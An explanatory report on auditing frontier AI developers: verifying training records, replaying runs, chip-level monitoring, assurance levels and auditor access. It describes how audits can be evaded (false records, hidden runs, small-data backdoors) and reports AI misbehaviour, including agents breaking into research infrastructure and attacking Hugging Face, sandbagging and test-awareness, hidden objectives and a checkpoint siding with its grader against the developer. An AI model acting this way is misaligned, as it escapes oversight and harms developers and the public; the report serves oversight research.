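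The answers to the index's questions about training give outsiders little to work with. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of the index, covers o3 and o4-mini. On the first 29 indicators, which deal with data and computing power, OpenAI earned one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It missed the point for the size of its training data, which required only a figure accurate to one digit. OpenAI called its filtering process rigorous, but the assessors found no substantive information about the methods. It also scored zero on whether an independent party has direct access to the training data, though its November 2026 agreements with outside assessors might now earn it that point.

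The index measures disclosure, so a company's score doesn't show how well it keeps records or whether those records would pass an audit.

OpenAI also released a series of measurements in November 2026 that frontier developers normally keep secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 predict text after pre-training. The measure is log-perplexity:

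L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the fragment of text that actually came next, and N is the number of fragments. Lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing major results in mathematics scored about 0.76. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the correct fragment rose from 37% to 47% between the first of these models and the last. Pachocki expects further leaps in ability at around 0.68 to 0.70, and wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they can monitor their models better.

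These figures are hard for outsiders to check. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains that OpenAI measured them on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had kept out of training. Without that code and the models, nobody else can repeat the measurement. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* also raises the concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into fragments, which would make older and newer scores hard to compare. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi doubts but thinks possible.

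Microsoft has shown how others could check such a figure. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code and reported a score of 0.819. The scores are comparable because both companies' models divide text the same way. But Microsoft measured its own model, so outsiders still have to trust Microsoft. An auditor with the test text and a checkpoint whose hash matched the training record could compute the score independently.

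Even an accurate score would miss much of a model's capability. GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training such as reinforcement learning, thezvi argues. Pachocki also acknowledges that written reasoning greatly improves a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. An auditor checking whether a developer had kept to an agreed limit would therefore need the reinforcement learning records too.

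### What a record costs

A full training record contains most of what a rival would like to know, including which data worked and how the graders score attempts. Pachocki admits that even a single series of perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent. Developers can reduce the risk of exposing such information by publishing signed pointers, which Ojewale and colleagues describe as references to private records with a few harmless details, such as a version number and a hash. An auditor can later confirm that a private file is the one the developer pointed to, but still has to open the file to judge its contents.

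Keeping the whole record in one place also makes it a better target for thieves. OpenAI's agents broke into part of the company's research infrastructure in July 2026, so the record should be kept on a separate system that the models in training can't access.

Logs of internal use and training data may contain private conversations and medical details. Ojewale and colleagues recommend storing summaries where possible, removing personal information and logging who reads the log. They also warn that audit trails should not become an excuse to spy on workers. Write-once storage is also a problem because people may have a legal right to get their data deleted. A developer could keep personal text in ordinary storage and put only its hash in the permanent log. It would have to add random characters to the text before hashing it, or someone could hash a list of likely names and look for matches.

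Some disclosures also carry legal risk. Anthropic recently listed its shares, and thezvi suggests that publishing its perplexity scores now could be risky under US securities law. Investors might ask why the scores weren't in its prospectus.

Copyright may do the most to discourage good records, because a list of every data source is as useful to an author who wants to sue as it is to an auditor. But open data also helps people find serious faults. Stanford researchers were able to look for and find images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, because the dataset was open.

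Developers may have to bear some of these costs anyway. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would be hard to produce without detailed records. But a company that expects lawsuits still has a reason to record as little as it can. A law could require particular entries and penalise gaps. Preventing false entries would be harder, because a hash protects an entry from later changes whether or not it was true when written.

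## How a training record can be proved true

A developer could train a model on forbidden data, then give auditors a false record claiming that a different run, with approved data and plausible settings, produced it. Every hash in the record would match because the developer computed the hashes from the false entries. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) design their tests for this kind of developer, which will lie only if it expects not to be caught.

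The finished model is harder to fake. Its weights depend on the training data, the order of that data and the settings, so following a false record would almost certainly produce different weights. A government could detect a false record by repeating the whole run, but doing this for every developer would take as much computing power as all of them use together. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that need only a small fraction of the original run's computing power.

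### Re-running random segments

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that it had done the training. At each step of training, a program computes

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η∇L,

where W stands for the weights, η for the learning rate (how far to move them) and ∇L for the gradient, the direction in which the model's error on the current batch of data rises fastest. Anyone who has one checkpoint, the data that came next and the settings can compute the next checkpoint. Working backwards from a finished model to an invented history takes at least as much computation as training did, according to the analysis by Jia and colleagues.

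An audit based on this idea runs as follows:

1. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run and records which data it used between each one and the next.
2. It lodges hashes of the checkpoints and the data with an outsider.
3. The auditor picks some segments of the run at random.
4. For each segment, the auditor loads the first checkpoint, trains on the recorded data and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

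The developer has to submit its hashes before the auditor chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, the developer could prepare accurate entries for those segments and leave the rest false.

If a run has 10,000 segments and 1% of them are false, a segment picked at random has a 99% chance of being honest. The chance that 300 picks are all honest is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor has a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment. The chance falls quickly when fewer segments are false:

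| False segments out of 10,000 | Chance of catching one by re-running 300 | Segments to re-run for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Re-running 300 segments takes 3% of the original computation and would probably expose a developer that had swapped a large part of its data, but it offers little protection against a targeted change. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a few pieces of data are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Those pieces could all fit into one segment, and the check would then have only a 3% chance of detecting them. At those odds, the penalty would have to be more than 33 times what the developer gains by cheating to make honesty the better choice.

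Proof-of-learning also assumed a weaker opponent than an auditor may face. Jia and colleagues considered a thief who did not know how the training had gone and wanted to spend less on faking its history than the owner had spent on the real run. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out that a developer under audit knows the true history and might pay for a second full run to hide the first. Other researchers soon found ways for even the weaker opponent to fool the original scheme. For example, a cheat can choose "random" starting weights already close to the finished model, or craft data that pushes the weights where the cheat wants them.

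### Binding the run to its data

Choi and colleagues call their goal proof-of-training-data: a developer should be able to convince an auditor that a particular dataset produced a particular set of weights. They block both tricks by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data. A random seed, the number from which a program generates all its other random numbers, fixes both. The developer must compute the seed from the data:

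s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r),

where H is a hashing method, d₁ to dₐ are the pieces of data, ∘ means joining end to end and r is a number that the developer may pick so that it can repeat an experiment with a different seed. Changing one character in one document gives a new seed, and with it new starting weights and a new order. A developer can't craft a document to push the weights in a chosen direction halfway through the run, because it has to finalise the document before it can know what the weights will be at that point.

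The auditor then checks whether the model really read the data in the recorded order. Choi and colleagues found that a language model briefly does better on text it has just read. They measure this as

M(d, W) = average loss on text kept out of training − loss on d,

where loss is the model's error in predicting a text and d is one piece of training data. If the record is true, M tends to jump at the first checkpoint after the model read d. The auditor only has to run the model on the text, which takes much less computation than training. Testing 1% of the data in every segment adds about 1.3% to the cost of the original run, so this test can cover the whole run thinly, while re-running covers a few segments thoroughly.

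Choi and colleagues tried several kinds of cheating on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. When they joined the first part of one run to the last part of another, the model's memory of earlier data ended abruptly at the join. Fake checkpoints made by averaging real ones lacked the jumps in M. They could also usually tell when a segment had skipped some of its recorded data, even when it had skipped only 5%.

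Secretly added data was harder to detect, because an auditor can't test a model's memory of documents the auditor has never seen. Adding 50% more data of the same kind to one segment, or 5% more in the form of computer code, moved the weights suspiciously far, and re-running that segment confirmed the cheating. But Choi and colleagues accept that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. They would also miss a backdoor made by changing the weights slightly by hand. A developer might also hide a large change by lowering the learning rate for a while without recording it. The low-compute test therefore makes wholesale fraud riskier, but it can miss targeted changes much as random re-running can.

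### Why training does not repeat exactly

Some of this gap exists because an auditor who re-runs a segment cannot expect identical weights. The chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change how the result is rounded. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000 because each 4 is rounded away, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Different types of chip also split up long sums differently.

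An auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance. Choi and colleagues accept a segment if

distance between the two final checkpoints / average distance travelled < ε,

where the distance travelled is how far the weights moved during the segment, averaged over the original and the re-run. If ε is too small, the auditor will accuse honest developers, and if it is too large, a cheat can hide a small change within it.

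Reproducible operators are versions of the basic calculations in training that give results identical to the last binary digit on different types of hardware, which removes the need for tolerance. RepOps, a library of such operators from the company Gensyn, makes every machine add numbers in the same order and round at the same points. It also makes them treat extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's graphics chips already do this. Different chips normally generate different random numbers from the same seed, so RepOps computes each random number from the seed and that number's position in the sequence.

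The order of the data must not depend on the hardware either. Ordinary software often changes the order when engineers add or remove chips, so an auditor with one chip would train on different batches from a cluster with 48. Gensyn fixes one sequence of text in advance and divides it among however many chips are available.

### OPEN-1B

In September 2026 Gensyn published OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights that it trained in this way. Gensyn used 400 billion tokens (fragments of text) and 48 Nvidia H100 chips, and the training took 80,957 steps over 27.8 days. It has released the full pre-training dataset, the training code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a program for auditing any step. For each step, it also provides a hash covering the data, weights, gradients and internal state of the training method.

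To check a step, an auditor runs Gensyn's program on an ordinary computer. The program does the work of all 48 chips one after another, adds up their results in the cluster's order, and updates the weights. It then computes the hash, which must match the published one. Since the checkpoints are 100 steps apart, an auditor checking a step between two of them presumably has to replay the steps after the earlier checkpoint first.

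At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to replay a typical step and about 2.4 years to replay the whole run. They therefore propose that many independent volunteers each audit some of the steps. Because a replayed step must match the record exactly, even one altered document would show up in the step that used it, but only if somebody honest replays that step. A small random sample would probably miss one altered step among 80,957, so the volunteers would together have to cover the whole run.

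With full coverage, auditors could also prove that a dataset was not used in the run, because every step would match without it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists this kind of proof as an unsolved problem. OPEN-1B offers a solution for developers willing to publish everything.

On the full cluster, OPEN-1B's training software ran about five times slower than standard software training a model of the same design, not counting the hashing, which added six seconds per step. With hashing included, Donaghy and colleagues' figures imply a slowdown of almost seven times. They expect to eliminate most of the hashing time by computing the hashes on the training chips. They had already saved time by using less precise numbers in much of the model, which made its predictions slightly worse.

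A training run that needs five times the usual computation would take fifteen months instead of three on the same chips. A developer in a close race is unlikely to accept that delay unless its rivals do too. Partly because of the overhead, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B.

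OPEN-1B is also tiny by frontier standards. A common rule of thumb, six operations per weight per token, puts its training at about 4 × 10²¹ operations. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took about 80 times as many, and today's frontier models take far more. OPEN-1B shows that exact replay can work on a real cluster for a month, though the evidence comes from the company that built it. Gensyn also describes RepOps as proprietary, which conflicts with the system's aim of making trust unnecessary. The run covered only pre-training, not the reinforcement learning that shapes a modern agent's behaviour.

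### Replaying reinforcement learning

In pre-training, a developer can fix all the data before the first step. In reinforcement learning, the model produces much of the data as it attempts tasks, and that data depends on weights that don't exist yet, so a developer can't compute a seed from the whole dataset at the start. Choi and colleagues' method can handle data that arrives in large batches, with a new seed for each batch, but only if the developer has the batch before training on it begins. They say it does not apply to reinforcement learning, and Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to it.

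If the record contains every attempt and its score, an auditor with reproducible operators could still recompute how the weights changed in response. The auditor would then have to establish that the model made those attempts. To do this, the auditor could feed a recorded attempt back into the checkpoint that supposedly wrote it and compute how probable each fragment was. If the checkpoint would almost never have written that text, the attempt is suspect.

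This doesn't work for text that came from a tool. When an agent searches the web or runs a program on a shared server, the result may depend on the time, the load on the server or what other agents have just done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, acted on what others had posted on their message board. To replay one agent's work, an auditor would have to restore the message board and every server the agent used as they were at that moment, including servers that belonged to another company.

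A developer could avoid some of this by training agents in sealed environments and saving each environment's complete state. For the rest, an auditor would have to rely on logs from a system that neither the agents nor the training team can alter. Such logs are evidence of what the tools returned, but no calculation can confirm them. As reinforcement learning makes up more of training, the strongest methods of proof cover a smaller share of it.

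### Zero-knowledge proofs

All these methods require showing the data and the weights to someone, or to everyone in the case of OPEN-1B. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes cryptographic methods that could avoid this. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that they know a secret without revealing it. A succinct proof, which can also be zero-knowledge, is a short certificate that a computer carried out a calculation correctly. Checking the certificate usually takes much less work than repeating the calculation.

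For a training run, the developer would publish hashes of the training data, the code, the starting weights and the final weights. It would then produce a proof that running this code on this data turned the starting weights into the final ones. The auditor could check the proof without seeing any of the files. Because the proof would cover every step, a single altered segment would be as likely to be detected as a thousand.

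Producing such a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it proves. In 2023 Choi and colleagues called cryptographic methods impractically slow for training, and Shavit also ruled them out for the largest runs. Allen and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that combining cryptography and AI was still at a very early stage. Proofs about small calculations, such as whether a filter found any banned phrases in a committed dataset, will probably become practical before proofs about a whole frontier run.

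A proof also covers only the statement that the developer chose to prove. Even if a developer proves that a certain dataset produced a certain model, the dataset could still be full of pathogen instructions. Proofs about tool use have a similar limit. According to Allen and colleagues, cryptography can confirm that a program fetched a page from a particular website, but not that the page was correct.

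### Evidence from the chips

So far the auditor has started from a run that the developer declared. Shavit starts from the chips instead. His system has three parts:

- At random moments, built-in software on each chip briefly pauses the work and hashes the model weights in the chip's memory. The chip keeps the hash or sends it, signed, to a server that the inspectors trust.
- Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner must produce the training record that explains it. Both sides then test the record on a cluster that they trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors never see the data itself.
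- Governments keep a directory of who owns every specialised AI chip, starting at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough for efficient training.

If an owner can't explain a hash, the inspectors have evidence of a hidden run. The number of chips that they must inspect in a year is about

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−fT))),

where p is the chance of detection they want, q is the share of the owner's chips that a hidden run would occupy for a year, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day and T is the number of days in an inspection period. With one snapshot every ten days and monthly inspections, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one snapshot per period. For an owner with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates how many inspections would give a 90% chance of catching runs of different sizes:

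| Hidden run | Operations | Chips needed for a year | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size as GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 10 | 24,300 |
| Same size as Google's PaLM (2022) | 2.56 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 2,980 |
| Projected model with a trillion weights | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | 60 |

Large runs are easier to catch because they leave traces on more chips. Shavit estimates that about 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ operations across ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

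The estimate assumes all the chips have the necessary features, which many of the hundreds of thousands of AI chips sold by 2023 lacked. Shavit also knew of no simple way for a chip to tell AI training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss adding a secure processor to existing chips, inside a casing that destroys the chip if somebody tampers with it. They thought engineers could probably design and test one version in under two years, but that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research.

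### What a true record leaves open

A proved record shows what the developer did, but not that the model is safe. If a grader rewarded copying, as OpenAI's did, a perfect replay would reproduce the copying, the reward and the model. It would also reproduce a hidden loyalty that somebody had planted in the approved data. Auditors still have to study the data, the graders and the finished model, but with a proved record they can be sure they are studying the right ones.

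A true record of one training run also can't rule out another that the developer never declared. A company could give its auditors the record of an exemplary run while training a more dangerous model elsewhere. To rule this out, the auditors need an account of all the developer's computing power.

Scher and Thiergart describe how such accounting could work. The developer lists everything its chips did, the auditor verifies as much of the list as possible, and the developer then shows that the unverified chip time is too short for a forbidden run. An owner of 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. Shavit's trillion-weight model would take about 35 million of them, or 4%, at the chips' top speed. If the auditor can verify more than 96% of the chip-hours, too few remain for that run. To exclude a run the size of GPT-3, the auditor would have to verify more than 99.99%.

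Many chips on the list will be used to answer customers' questions, and developers can't easily prove that those chips weren't also doing other work. Scher and Thiergart think that measurements such as power consumption probably couldn't distinguish training from other work if a determined state were trying to disguise it. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a link to the outside that is fast enough to send text to customers and too slow to exchange the gradients for a large training run. That would make it hard to use these chips for hidden pre-training. They could probably still generate attempts for reinforcement learning, which are mostly text, and a smaller group of chips with fast links could then update the weights.

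The accounts must also include chips that the developer rents or buys through someone else, which is why Shavit wants a directory of chip owners. Scher and Thiergart also expect interviews and protected whistleblowers to help, because a large secret run needs staff. Governments checking one another's compliance with a treaty would need all of this on a larger scale.

Accounting for chip-hours is unlikely to catch a small training run, because a developer can give a finished model a new behavior with a brief round of extra training that uses a negligible share of the total. If the developer releases the altered model, an auditor with access to the servers can detect the change by comparing the model's hash with that of the last declared checkpoint. But the developer could release the declared model and keep the altered one for its own staff, and an auditor would find that copy only by inspecting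 the developer's internal systems.

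## How much an auditor needs to see

All of these checks depend on what the developer lets the auditor see. An auditor who can only send questions to a model can't search its training data, read its graders or find an altered copy that only staff use. Developers have reasons to refuse most requests for access, so it matters which kinds of access an auditor can do without.

### Kinds of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three kinds of access to a model. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and reads the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the numbers behind the output, such as the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text. White-box access covers everything inside the model: its weights, its activations (the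 numbers it computes on the way from input to output) and the right to train it further. Auditors may also ask for material from outside the model:

| Access | What it lets an auditor do |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Test what the model does when someone asks for something dangerous |
| Chain of thought | Judge whether a model that fails a task was unable or unwilling to do it |
| Probabilities | Measure abilities more precisely with the same number of questions |
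| Activations | Look for signs of lying or hidden knowledge that don't reach the output |
| Weights | Retrain the model to bring out abilities it conceals |
| Training data, environments and graders | Search for whatever might have taught the model a bad habit |
| Code | Check that filters and monitors work as the developer claims |
| Documents and staff | Find out who made a decision and whether they followed the written policy |

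The auditor also needs the right version of the model. A released product may refuse to discuss pathogens even if it can give detailed answers about them, so auditors ask for a version without refusals or filters. They also need enough time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Reading the chain of thought can change an auditor's conclusion even when the answers look fine. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo suggested to GPT-5.5 that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its answers showed no sign of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning that the model recognised it was being tested.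 An auditor who saw only the answers would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical access | Duration | Cost | What it would probably miss |
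|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs, reasoning and probabilities from several versions of a model; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Undisclosed models and deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some model internals; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; interviews across the company | Months | $1 million or more | Sophisticated fraud and problems in systems the auditor didn't sample |
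| AAL-3, high | All models and training data; continuous monitoring; any process or decision | Years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure; hardware tests; inspections at short notice | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of the company's statements. It might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, it might repeat the company's own tests, get the same results and confirm that staff followed the release procedure. It would still assume that nobody was actively deceiving it.

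Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if heavy investment began soon. Those dates look optimistic, since they also call AAL-3 very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible. Proofs of training and full accounts of computing power belong to the top two levels.

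The recommended levels would therefore do little against a developer that lies whenever it expects to get away with it. AAL-2 could still catch a company that drops a check because it is in a hurry and doesn't hide this well. That would be quite useful if competitive pressure mostly leads to carelessness rather than fraud.

### Why audit the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading about the company's overall risk. Most obviously, an auditor might test the flagship product while staff use something riskier. An audit limited to OpenAI's products would have missed the unreleased research models involved in the Hugging Face attack.

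A system can also change while the model stays the same. If engineers give a model a new tool or relax a filter, it may be able to do more harm even though its weights and their hash are unchanged. Parts that are safe separately can be harmful together, for example when a model refuses a dangerous request in one conversation but helps with pieces of it in several others. And if a company protects its public service well but stores its weights carelessly, a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

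To find such problems, an auditor has to look at how the company allocates its computing power and who makes decisions, as well as at its models. A broad audit could become a mere inspection of paperwork, and Brundage and colleagues worry about auditing becoming a checkbox exercise.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how uneven an auditor's access can be. The three investigators read internal transcripts that few outsiders see. But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and couldn't query the main model involved, Goyal and colleagues report. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose during training, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did but not how they had learned to do it.

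### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers can test how much access helps an auditor by hiding something in a model and seeing who finds it. Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, ran such an auditing game in 2025 with a language model that had a hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

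This is evidence for deep access, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered, because the successful team had both the weights and the data. A contest between teams also partly measures their members' skill.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran a similar game, described in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*. A red team trained five models, some to do badly on certain tests deliberately and the others to serve as decoys. A blue team then tried ten methods of telling them apart. Black-box methods largely failed because the red team had trained its models to imitate weaker ones very closely. Probes, small programs trained to recognise patterns in activations, worked somewhat better until the red team gave the models odd habits that set off false alarms.

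Retraining was the most powerful method. Whenever the blue team trained a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test, the model regained its full ability. But honest models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at proving it had occurred. An auditor also needs permission to train the model, which developers often withhold.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, got a different result on a larger set of models. They gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained it not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool. That tool was still a black-box one, in which a second AI model wrote many pieces of raw text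 for the target to continue.

White-box tools did worse. They helped with some models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but hardly at all with those that had learned from example conversations. This was partly because the agent often ignored or misread the tools' output, so skilled people might get more out of them. Even the best tool lost most of its advantage on the hardest models.

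The two results are easier to reconcile given what the models were hiding. A model that flatters users does so in its outputs, so the auditor mainly needs to ask enough varied questions. A model that imitates a weaker one may produce nothing suspicious. Some of the most useful access in *AuditBench* was also the freedom to prompt the model in unusual ways, such as giving it raw text to continue, which a normal chat window doesn't allow. A developer can grant this access without revealing any weights.

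Neither experiment tested what an auditor could learn by following a real training run. Apollo wants outsiders to be able to test intermediate checkpoints, read training data and attempts, and review how staff responded to warning signs. It fears that scheming (covertly working against the developer) may appear partway through training and be hidden by the end. MINT Research describes an Apollo study of checkpoints from one of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs. In one scenario, after some extra training by Apollo, an early checkpoint sided with the grader against the developer's wishes 40% of the time and a late one did so 87% of the time. This is good evidence that behaviour can change a lot during a run, but not that the behaviour later becomes hidden.

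### Trading access for data and computing power

An auditor can ask for data and computing power as well as access. Goyal and colleagues compared the three by training probes with different combinations of them for three tasks. They counted data as the number of queries the auditor can make and measured computing power by the size of the auditor's probe.

The first task was to estimate how unfairly a model treats two groups:

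gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into two classes) with different gaps between their approval rates for two groups. A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, for example, has a gap of 0.15. Probes then estimated these gaps, using between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With reasonably large probes, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

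This makes sense because the formula uses only the model's outputs. If the answers are yes or no and the auditor divides n queries equally between the groups, the standard error of a simple estimate is at most 1/√n. This limit is 0.1 with 100 queries and 0.01 with 10,000, whether or not the auditor can see inside the model.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. For example, a bank might hide a rejection by reporting the answer for a similar applicant whom the model accepted. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

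Probes given only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they were allowed. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output (one stage of the model's internal calculation) added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Even full access therefore brought the score to only about 0.69, which left a lot of manipulation undetected.

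The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The average scores were roughly these:

| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A probe given one of the model's hidden layers and 100 transcripts did slightly better than a probe given no hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, so on average access to that layer helped more than a thirtyfold increase in data. Goyal and colleagues call such a comparison an exchange rate. Further layers added 0.01 or less each, which suggests that a developer could share one layer and keep the rest private without weakening the audit much.

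An exchange rate like this could help an auditor negotiate, but it doesn't always hold. If the auditor sees only yes-or-no answers, no number of extra queries will expose the manipulation in the second task. The rate also differs between models. With Mistral, one of the four, more data could make up for the missing layers. Unfamiliar kinds of lies were much harder to detect. Probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and 0.67 on other kinds. Larger probes did slightly better on both, but more data often made probes slightly worse on other kinds, probably because they had learned the details of one kind of lie rather than what lies have in common.

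### From small classifiers to frontier models

Each small classifier has fewer than 900 weights, based on the layer sizes that Goyal and colleagues give. Some of the probes had 200,000, so the auditor's tool could be more than 200 times as large as the model under audit, an advantage nobody will have over a frontier model.

The fairness result probably carries over in part, because the arithmetic of averages is the same for a model of any size, but it assumes that the auditor knows which inputs to try. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) found substantial bias inside language models where a black-box test had shown little. The manipulation result is harder to extend. Swapped answers would be easier to spot in a language model's text, because a paragraph usually contains a lot of information about the question it answers, while a yes or no contains almost none.

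The lie detection study used much larger models and is more informative, but Goyal and colleagues trained its probes on examples they could label as lies or honest answers. An auditor facing a new frontier model may have no such labels for the lies it most wants to catch. Goyal and colleagues also didn't vary access to weights, training data, documents or staff, so their exchange rates don't show how much of the access at the higher assurance levels an auditor could give up.

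Computing power may matter more for measuring what a frontier model can do than it did for detecting lies. OpenAI reports that in tests by the AI Security Institute, raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its results on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor with full access but a small token budget could easily conclude that such a model is safer than it is.

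### Testing a model without seeing it

Evaluators, like developers, have secrets to protect. If an evaluator sends test questions to a company's servers, the company might train its next model on them. The alternative is for the company to give the evaluator its weights, which almost never happens.

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed region of a processor that offers a way around this. Whoever runs the computer can't read the enclave's memory, as *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* explains, and the hardware can provide evidence of which program is running inside. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety tests inside an enclave, even if the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute used GPT-2 and public data in an earlier trial, in 2024,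 so neither side had a real secret to protect.

In August 2026, Google announced a pilot on one of its commercial models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. One of the evaluators was AVERI, a research institute that Brundage leads. It used unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry group that maintains AI benchmarks. According to MINT Research, the method worked roughly as follows:

1. Google and AVERI agreed in advance on the code that the enclave would run. Either could hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts were only supposed to use approved functions with no route to the network.
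2. The hardware produced evidence that the enclave was running the agreed code.
3. Google sent in its encrypted weights and AVERI its encrypted prompts.
4. The model answered the prompts inside the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluator's prompts and the evaluator could not see the model's weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the model's responses either. Both accounts come from participants, since Isaac, Messing and Lum work at Google and OpenMined made the software.

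The pilot fell short of its design in several ways. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite using approved functions, so AVERI accepted code that it couldn't fully inspect. Google's own services also signed and checked the evidence about what was running, so AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. The model fitted on a single chip, while larger ones need many chips working together. Encryption seems to add little computation, less than 5% by Nvidia's measurements. Most of the work went into legal agreements and code review.

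AVERI also saw only the model's answers, so this was a black-box test in Charnock and colleagues' terms. The enclave protected the questions but gave the evaluator no further access to the model. In principle, the same method could run an agreed program on activations or training data and release only the result. That would suit routine checks but would be awkward for an investigation, where the auditor would need approval for another program each time a discovery raised a new question.

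### How much developers should grant

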